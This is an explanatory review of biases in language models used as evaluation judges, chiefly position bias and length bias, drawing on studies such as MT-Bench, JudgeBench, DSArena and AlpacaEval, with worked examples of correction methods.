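### Whose preference should count?

Low agreement between a judge and people can mean that either is wrong or that they apply different criteria. In the *DSArena* comparisons, users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, and the judges did so 57% of the time. In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other, two of them on the grounds that it handled incomplete data properly and didn't treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

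Sun and colleagues found 37 pairs in which one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The same judges had decided which report was more correct, so their higher rate doesn't show that they chose better than the users. An independent statistician would have to check the reports to establish that the users were wrong. Users may also have had good reason to value a chart that made the main result easy to see.

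Model judges don't consistently agree more with either experts or ordinary users. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with a model judge on 80% of questions about diet and mental health, more often than specialists did. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model judges agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries, though not on their fluency.

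The right standard for checking a judge's verdict depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Users' votes are the natural standard if the question is whether customers will like a chatbot's tone. Specialists are better at judging whether dietary advice is safe, even if users like the advice. When an answer can be checked directly, as in JudgeBench, the evaluator doesn't need anyone's preference.

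People within any of these groups may still disagree for good reasons, and a majority label hides that disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that evaluators who reduce several ratings to a single correct label can choose a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one they would have chosen by other methods.

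## How much does the order of the two outputs matter?

An order swap tests a judge without requiring the evaluator to decide which people to check it against. The evaluator shows the judge the same pair twice, with the outputs exchanged the second time. If the winner changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever output is better.

Judging each pair in both orders takes only one extra call, and a change in the verdict is clear evidence of a problem. A judge that gives the same verdict both times can still be wrong, since it may make the same mistake in both orders.

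### Three measures of position bias

Researchers summarize the results of order swaps in different ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the swap changes which output wins. Slot preference is the share of pairs for which the first slot wins both times, minus the share for which the second slot does. A third measure is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, minus one half.

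Three invented judges show how these measures differ. Each compares 100 pairs in both orders, without ties:

| Judge | Same output wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Flip rate | Slot preference | First-slot share minus one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 15 | 15 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

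Suppose judges P and Q each compare 100 pairs of outputs in both orders, and each changes its preference on 30 pairs when the order is swapped. On those 30 pairs, P favors neither position, while Q always picks the output shown first. If the other 70 verdicts split evenly between two models and one model's output is always shown first, that model's win rate would be 50% under P and 65% under Q. A third judge, R, ignores the outputs entirely but has perfect repeat reliability, because it gives the same verdict each time a pair is shown in the same order.

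Without ties, the last column is always half the slot preference, because a pair with a consistent winner adds one win to each slot. The last column therefore can never exceed half the flip rate.

Real judges show the same contrasts. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Minimax M2.7 flipped on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, but its share of first-slot wins was only 0.020 away from one half. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9%, and its share was 0.192 away, even though its repeat reliability was 0.992. (The 0.192 is more than half the flip rate. The two figures come from separate runs, and ties may count differently in each.)

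Flips that favor neither slot overall can be random, or they can occur because the judge prefers the first slot on some kinds of input and the second on others. Minimax had the lowest repeat reliability of the judges tested, 0.888, so some of its flips are probably noise.

### The first findings, in 2023

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions. One answer in each pair came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single prompt, and the answer with the higher score won.

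| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna could lose to ChatGPT on nearly all of the 80 questions or beat it on 66 of them, depending on which output came first.

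Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by using pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of these pairs, favored the first answer on 30%, and favored the second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%.

Claude-v1 favored whichever output came first on 75% of the pairs. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, that share fell to 11%, and the model favored the second output on 29%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". An evaluator who swaps the outputs but always calls the first one "Assistant A" can't distinguish position bias from name bias.

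The direction of the bias also differed between the studies. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-3.5, favored the second slot in the tests by Wang and colleagues, while GPT-3.5 favored the first slot on the MT-Bench pairs. The prompts may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues asked for scores before an explanation and the MT-Bench prompt asked for an explanation before a label.

### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

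Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended these tests to 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, where the judges had to pick a winner, consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also introduced a score for slot preference. Let *r* be the share of pairs that flip toward the second slot and *p* the share that flip toward the first. The score weights each by its share of all flips, but the weights cancel:

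*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*) = *r* − *p*

After rescaling, the score runs from −1, when the first slot always wins, to 1, when the second always does. This is the slot preference defined above with the sign reversed, and we can combine it with consistency to calculate how often a judge flips toward each slot. GPT-4 Turbo was consistent on 75% of MT-Bench pairs and scored 0.02, so its flips split almost evenly, with roughly 12% of pairs flipping toward the first slot and 13% toward the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro was consistent on 62% and scored 0.23, so about 8% flipped toward the first slot and 30% toward the second.

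Chance doesn't explain flips like these. When Shi and colleagues ran identical prompts three times, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its most common answer 97% of the time. Most of the other judges were about as stable.

A judge's preference for the first or second slot may change from one task to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.01) but favored the second slot on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 was also almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.02) but favored the first slot on DevBench (−0.13).

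Shi and colleagues' best-known result is that judges flip less often when the two models differ more in quality. This follows partly from how they measured the difference. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every model a win rate of exactly 50%, so the measured difference would be zero however much the outputs differed in quality. A model can reach a win rate of 90% only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of its pairs.

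Pairs give better evidence when something other than the judge's own verdicts establishes the gap in quality. Alpaca was clearly weaker than ChatGPT, and swapping the order changed GPT-4's results on 5% of Vicuna's pairs with Alpaca, compared with 46% of its pairs with ChatGPT.

JudgeBench, where only one answer in each pair is correct, adds something to this. These are the flip rates that Norman and colleagues measured:

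| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The two outputs in every JudgeBench pair differ greatly in quality, but only some judges can detect the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on this benchmark, rarely flip their verdict when the outputs are swapped. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least accurate, flips on a quarter of the pairs. So the flip rate seems to depend on the difference the judge can detect, which may be much smaller than the real one.

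### Position bias in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far each judge's share of first-slot wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 was at 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. Models from the same family could also differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125 compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the reasoning models ran with little or no reasoning, so the figures may overstate their bias in normal use.

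A flip rate also depends on the pairs and the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on about 20% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' study but on 7.7% in Norman and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues compared every model with Vicuna-13B and allowed no ties, while Norman and colleagues used pairs that people had judged and allowed ties.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. Its first-slot share on MT-Bench was only 0.041 from one half. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had it compare summaries from the SummEval dataset and answer with a single letter. There, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

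From such data Zhang and colleagues estimated a position effect for each judge. Their estimates imply that, excluding ties, Haiku would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek 55%. Checking Haiku only on MT-Bench would not have revealed this bias. Either the task or the one-letter prompt could be responsible, since both differed from the MT-Bench test.

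### The slot next to the article

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, studied pairs of summaries that are hard to tell apart. Four models each summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, which gave 1,200 pairs. A program counted the words and sent summaries back for revision until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, so length was unlikely to decide the outcome. Four judges compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time.

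The researchers also varied the layout of the prompt. The article came either before the two summaries or after them. This table shows how often the same slot won in both orders:

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
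| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Adding the two columns for a layout gives the flip rate, which ranged from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight cases, the slot next to the article won more often, meaning the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. This pattern is clearest for DeepSeek-V3.1, which favored the opposite slot when the article moved.

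The pattern may not hold in general. Zhang and colleagues also put the source text first, so their judges should have favored the first summary, but all three favored the second. GPT-4o-mini, the one exception in the table, is the only judge in both studies, and it leaned toward the second position in both when the source came first.

Some of these flips may have little to do with position. Zarei and colleagues ran a second version of the prompt that differed only in offering a tie. When the judge picked a winner under both versions, it picked a different one in 10% to 24% of cases. Verdicts on close pairs therefore seem sensitive to almost any change in the prompt. This sensitivity can't explain DeepSeek's results, though, because nearly all of those flips went the same way.

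### Why would position matter?

One suspected cause is causal attention, a design used in most language models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first output when processing the second, but not the reverse. Zheng and colleagues named this as a possible cause in 2023. Zarei and colleagues cite later work that found that causal attention favors earlier positions.

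Causal attention explains how order can affect a model's choice, but it doesn't explain well which position the model favors. If causal attention always favored earlier text, Claude Haiku 4.5 wouldn't choose the second summary so consistently, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wouldn't change its preference when the article moves.

The other cause Zheng and colleagues suspected is training data, because a model could learn to favor a position where the better or correct option tends to appear. The evidence for this is indirect. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, placing the correct answer under A for every question, then under B, and so on. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by 1.6 percentage points between the best and worst positions without examples in the prompt, and by 10.1 points with five solved examples. For the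 smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of correct answers in the examples can cause a bias. If five examples can do that, millions of training texts presumably can too, but none of these studies traced a judge's preference back to its training data.

Zarei and colleagues favor a third explanation, that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality but must choose. This fits the low flip rates on unequal pairs and the results on JudgeBench, where the judges that can't identify the correct answer flip most.

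However, a constant push toward one slot would produce the same pattern. If the first slot always adds a fixed amount to an output's chances, it will change the winner only when the difference in quality is smaller than that amount, so flips will still cluster on close pairs. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to check whether order also shifts the judge's probabilities on pairs with a clear difference in quality, as it would under a constant push but not under a fallback.

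Zarei and colleagues checked whether flips occurred on the most similar summaries. Measured similarity in meaning averaged 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for consistent pairs, a negligible difference. They conclude that all their pairs were so close that position could decide any of them. But two summaries can be worded almost identically and differ in one false number, so similarity is a poor measure of the gap in quality, and the result is weak evidence either way.

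A combination of these explanations is most likely. Architecture and training probably give each judge some tendency to favor one position, the prompt can strengthen or reverse that tendency, and it affects the verdict when the judge detects little difference between the outputs.

### One pair under four methods

Suppose a judge picks X over Y with probability 0.80 when X comes first and 0.45 when X comes second. An evaluator can turn this into a result in several ways:

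| Method | Calls | Result for X | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one label | 1 | Probably a win if first, a narrow loss if second | The individual verdict |
| Both orders, conflict counts as a tie | 2 | Tie | The lean toward X |
| Both orders, average the probabilities | 2 | 0.625 | The size of X's lead |
| Both orders, remove the position effect | 2 | 0.644 | A position effect that varies between pairs |

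The last row uses log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula adds and subtracts scores. A probability *p* has log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 0.80 becomes 1.39 and 0.45 becomes −0.20. Assume that position adds a fixed amount when X comes first and takes away the same amount when X comes second:

quality gap + position effect = 1.39

quality gap − position effect = −0.20

Half the sum of the two equations gives a quality gap of 0.59, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.79. Because the position effect is larger than the quality gap, swapping the order changes which label is more likely. Without the position effect, X wins with probability logistic(0.59), or about 64%.

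Randomizing the order takes the least work and works well for comparing two models over many inputs. If each model comes first about half the time, neither benefits overall from the judge's preference for one position. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive option, because any single verdict may still be due to position. It is a bad choice when individual verdicts matter, such as when a developer uses them to train a model.

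The conservative option is to have the judge compare the outputs in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts conflict. If each tie counts as half a win, this gives the same win rate on average as judging each pair once in random order, with less noise. Neither method recovers quality differences that the judge missed. For example, a judge that always picked the first output would give every model a win rate of 50% on average. A tie from conflicting verdicts also doesn't show whether the two outputs are equally good or the judge is strongly biased toward one position.

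Averaging the results from both orders still favors the better output if the position effect is constant, but it understates the lead when the effect is large. With a quality gap of 1 and a position effect of 3, both in log-odds, the better output has a 0.98 probability of winning in the favored position and 0.12 in the other. The average is 0.55, compared with 0.73 if there were no position effect. A clearly better model could therefore look only slightly better than its opponent.

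The last two methods need probabilities. For most frontier judges, the evaluator has to estimate these from repeated calls, which is expensive. With 20 calls, an estimate of 0.80 would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Swapping the outputs helps most when it replaces repeated calls in a single order. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the majority opinion of three annotators on 60.9% of 80 questions with six calls in one order, and on 62.5% with three calls in each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains amount to one or two questions, so they are only suggestive.

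Evaluators can also use conflicting verdicts to decide which questions to give to a person. Wang and colleagues took the 16 questions, a fifth of the total, on which GPT-4's six verdicts varied most and replaced its verdicts with the annotators' majority opinion. The match rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. The same majority defined the right answers, so those 16 questions became correct automatically, and the rise implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 9 of them. A random choice of 16 would have included about 6 wrong verdicts, so conflicts are only a rough guide to weak verdicts.

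None of these methods corrects a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. If the judge misses a false claim in X each time, X will win each time.

### Remedies in the prompt

Telling the judge to ignore the order isn't enough. The prompts in both 2023 studies did so, and GPT-4 still changed its verdict on up to 46% of pairs.

Adding examples of good judgments worked better. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, one for each possible verdict, its consistency on the near-identical pairs rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts quadrupled the cost. The researchers also warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and that examples might introduce new biases, as Li and colleagues later observed on multiple-choice questions.

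Reasoning before answering also seems to help. On those questions, asking the model to think step by step reduced the gap between positions from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B, though it made no difference for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias. But their questions had one correct answer, which a model can work out before it considers the answer's position. When two summaries are about equally good, there may be no correct answer to work out. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b reasoned before each verdict and had the lowest flip rates of the four judges, but it still flipped on about a quarter of the pairs.

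A forced choice also prevents a judge from declaring a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often two outputs are equally good. For example, the verdicts could split evenly between the two outputs whether every pair is a tie or none is. Allowing ties should therefore remove some arbitrary choices.

When Zarei and colleagues added only an "Equal" option to the plain prompt, judges contradicted themselves more often in six of eight cases. The researchers counted a contradiction if swapping the order reversed the winner or if the judge chose a tie in only one order. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs now had a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but offering the option changed which summaries it picked, and its contradictions with the article first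 rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

They then combined the option with a step they call reflection. The judge first writes notes on each summary separately, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then reads both sets of notes and compares the summaries on each criterion. The notes stay the same in both orders, so position can affect only the final comparison.

This table shows how often the verdicts contradicted each other. The last column shows how often the same summary won in both orders once the judge had both changes:

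| Judge and layout | Plain prompt, forced choice | By criterion, neither change | By criterion, both changes | Consistent winner with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
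| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Zarei and colleagues compare the third column of figures with the second and report that the combination reduced contradictions by 44% to 65%. Judging by criterion without either change had usually increased contradictions, so an evaluator who starts from the plain prompt would see a smaller improvement in most cases. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, that evaluator would see contradictions rise from 28.0% to 36.0%.

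Much of the improvement comes from judges calling a tie in both orders, which they did on 51% to 67% of the comparisons. They named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%, compared with 47% to 76% under the plain prompt. The ties may be correct for summaries that are equivalent, but the study had no human verdicts to check them against. An evaluator who needs to know which of two models is better may get very few decisions.

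The judge also still shows position bias when it does pick a winner. With both changes and the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini picked the same winner in both orders on 8.9% of comparisons and reversed its choice on 9.3%. When it picked a winner both times, it therefore picked the same one only about half the time.

The contradictions were concentrated on informativeness, where the median rate was 42.7%. The median for fluency was 4.0%, and judges often called a tie in both orders. To compare informativeness, a judge has to decide which facts in the article matter most. The prompt for that criterion used the phrase "important information" without defining it, so a more precise criterion might reduce these contradictions too.

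### Estimating the position effect from many verdicts

Removing the position effect from a single pair requires probabilities. With many pairs, an evaluator can estimate it from labels alone. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(X beats Y) = logistic(score of X − score of Y ± position effect)

The sign is plus when X comes first and minus when it comes second. Each judge has its own position effect, estimated together with the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula that also allows ties. Their position effects are half as large for the same data, so the 0.79 in the example above would be about 0.40 on their scale.

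The method works only if the data can separate quality from position. If there are just two models, X and Y, and X's output always comes first, a strong X and a strong preference for the first output produce the same verdicts. The same problem arises if an evaluator compares every model with one baseline and always puts the baseline first, because the baseline's score then includes the position effect.

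Showing some pairs in both orders solves this. So can a loop of three models, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding up the log-odds that the first output wins gives

(X − Y + *b*) + (Y − Z + *b*) + (Z − X + *b*) = 3*b*

where the letters stand for the models' scores and *b* for the position effect. The scores cancel, leaving only the effect. But a judge whose preferences really ran in a circle could produce the same total, so swapping the order of some pairs is safer.

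Cai and colleagues tested the method with five order-sensitive judges on data from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. In one test, they swapped the order of only 5% of the comparisons, so the same models nearly always came first. A simple fit that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human verdicts. The fits with a position term remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

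The formula assumes that a judge's position effect is the same for every pair. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't. A judge might favor the first slot on coding questions and the second on writing. Its estimated overall effect could then be close to zero, and the correction would barely adjust the verdicts on either. Estimating a separate effect for each type of task would help, if there are enough verdicts of each type.

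Even a perfect correction removes only the effect of position, so the judge's verdicts may still differ from people's. Cai and colleagues therefore use a small set of human comparisons to adjust the scores. The choice of human raters also matters. Zhang and colleagues predicted individual raters' verdicts on SummEval. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, while accounting for its position effect, raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for crowd workers.

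## Do judges favour longer outputs, and is that an error?

Order can't make an output better, but length can. A longer output may cover something the shorter one leaves out, so a judge that often picks the longer one may simply be right. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and one output reads "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." A longer output could beat it in several ways:

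- **Longer outputs win more often.** The longer output adds that the egg should go into cold water afterward, so that it stops cooking. If it wins, the judge may be rewarding useful advice.
- **Added words win without adding content.** The longer output opens with "Timing is a key factor in achieving the perfect boiled egg" and then gives the same two times. If it wins, the extra words have counted in its favor although they tell the user nothing.
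- **Length counts although the criterion excludes it.** The evaluator asks only which output gives the correct times, and both do. If the longer one wins because it says more, the judge has departed from the criterion.

A high win rate for longer outputs is not in itself a bias. It becomes one if the extra words add nothing, or if the criterion doesn't reward what they add. A judge can also be biased towards shorter outputs, if it marks down useful detail.

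One way to separate bias from good judgment is to compare how often a judge picks the longer output with how often the longer output is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a collection of 419 pairs in which people have marked the better output. On the ordinary pairs, the judge picked the longer output 55% of the time, and the longer output was better 56% of the time. On one set of pairs designed to make the worse output look attractive, the judge picked the longer output 40% of the time, but the longer output was better only 13% of the time. The judge was therefore biased towards longer outputs on the second set, even though it picked them less often there.

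### People favor length too

Human judges also tend to prefer longer outputs. Zarei and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues' finding that people rate longer summaries more highly. *Style Over Substance* (2025), which compared crowd workers, experts and model judges, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. Length was the strongest stylistic influence on votes in Chatbot Arena.

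Some of this preference is reasonable, because longer answers often contain more information. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that they are also more likely to contain inaccuracies, which people may miss on difficult tasks. A judge that ignored length could do worse at predicting which answer users will choose. But if the evaluator wants the more accurate answer, choosing a longer, less accurate one is an error even if people would make the same choice.

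Even an evaluator who wants to copy people's preferences has a reason to worry about length. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because the data they analyzed showed similar biases in people. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise a model's score by making it write more. According to Dubois and colleagues, they could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

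### The repeated-list test and AlpacaEval

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges would prefer an answer made longer without new content. They took 23 answers from MT-Bench that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new version before the original. An answer with five items now had ten, with the first five repeating the last five in different words. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

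Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker judges were reacting to the padding. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%, but it was clearly less susceptible to padding than the other two.

Answer length could greatly affect a model's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to "Answer with as much detail as possible," its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

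Changing the prompt could also change how two models ranked. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both scored about 16%. Asking only Claude for more detail would have put it almost nine points ahead.

This test is less clean than the repeated lists because a detailed answer usually does contain more information, so part of the 41-point range may be a sensible response to better answers. The range still shows that AlpacaEval's ranking depended heavily on how much a model had been told to write.

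### Why the 2026 results seem to disagree

Newer results range from almost no effect of length to a very large one. Norman and colleagues found hardly any relation between length and verdicts in 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) found that some judges favoured longer answers while others leaned slightly toward shorter ones. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaborate answers in several cheap judges, and little or none in most of the strongest. In Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries, the longer summary usually won.

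These studies gave judges different kinds of extra words and measured different things:

| Study | What the longer output adds | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Whatever the models happened to write | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Soumik | Elaboration without new facts | Share preferring longer minus share preferring shorter | −0.12 to +0.44 |
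| Xu and colleagues | Authoritative-sounding clauses without content | Effect of elaboration, in log-odds | −0.98 to +1.78 |
| Zarei and colleagues | Possibly more of the article's facts | Share of decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74% |

Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers, where length and content vary together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 values were below 0.005. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, but caution that they used one prompt and one measure.

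The correlations are suspiciously close to zero. Even if length had no influence, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs. The cause could be how the calculation combined the two orders of each pair. Suppose a judge always picks the longer output. When that output comes first, the length difference is, say, +100 words and the verdict is "first". After the swap, the difference is −100 and the verdict is "second", so length and verdict are perfectly correlated. But if the calculation kept the difference at +100 after the swap, the two verdicts would cancel and the correlation would be zero. Only pairs on which the judge preferred a different output after the swap would then contribute, which would leave correlations of a few thousandths, like those in the results.

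Norman and colleagues' definition, the length of A minus the length of B, doesn't show which calculation they used. The figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared until someone recomputes them.

**Soumik** separated length from content with 50 pairs. In each, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the shorter version. These were the scores, where a positive number means a preference for the longer one:

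| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, but Claude's preference for the shorter one could be due to chance.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs, so even the judges that leaned toward shorter answers preferred longer ones when the extra length was useful.

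**Xu and colleagues** built answers to factual questions from true and false statements. Every answer had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. Some answers also had clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. Each pool had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. The researchers collected verdicts on every pair in both orders and checked how many of those five the resulting scores placed in the top five:

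| Judge | Effect of elaboration | Best five found, no correction | Best five found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

An effect of 1.78 means the more elaborate of two equally accurate answers would win about 86% of the time. With an effect of 0.05, it would win 51% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 are rough because they come from a single pool.

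When Xu and colleagues padded answers with obvious filler instead, the judge marked them down. They conclude that the bias is toward apparent substance rather than length. That may explain why repeated lists usually didn't mislead GPT-4 in 2023, while elaborate wording still misleads cheap judges. A judge can therefore pass a test that uses crude padding and still fail on padding that sounds informed.

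The direction of the bias can differ between models from the same family. Soumik's results could suggest that Claude models prefer concise answers. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward elaborate ones.

Zarei and colleagues first compared first-draft summaries from four models, which differed in length because no limit had been enforced. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and the winner was on average 13 to 14 words longer than the loser. The correlation between the length difference and the verdict was about 0.25. After the models revised their summaries to within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, the correlation to 0.16 and the average gap to about one word.

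The gap is the average of the winner's length minus the loser's, so it understates how much the summaries still differed in length. If the longer one wins 57% of the time and the size of the difference doesn't affect which one wins, an average gap of one word means the two typically differed by about seven words. The same calculation gives about 28 words before the revision.

The fall from 74% to 57% suggests that length, or something that goes with it, influenced many verdicts. But a summary that is 28 words longer can include another fact or two, and the revisions may have removed those facts. Without human verdicts to show whether the longer drafts were better, the 74% is evidence that longer summaries win more often, but not that the judges were wrong to choose them.

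In the 2026 results, several cheap or older judges reward wording that only sounds informative, while most of the strongest judges tested do so much less, at least on factual questions. These results don't support a general claim that judges favour length, or that length bias is solved.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval, term by term

Dubois and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval after the judge had given its verdicts. They asked what the win rate would be if the model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a formula with three terms to the judge's probabilities:

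P(model's output wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- **Model term.** This is the difference in overall strength between the evaluated model and the baseline, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.
- **Length term.** This is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(*d*), where *d* is the length difference between the two outputs in standard deviations. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and above 0.99 at three, so extra length counts less and less. Each model has its own coefficient.
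- **Instruction term.** Some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. This term combines the difficulty of the instruction with how strongly the model's results depend on it.

Suppose a model has a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8. On one instruction, its output is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. If the instruction term is zero, the formula predicts that the model wins with probability

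logistic(0.2 + 0.61) = logistic(0.81) = 69%

Setting the length term to zero leaves

logistic(0.2) = 55%

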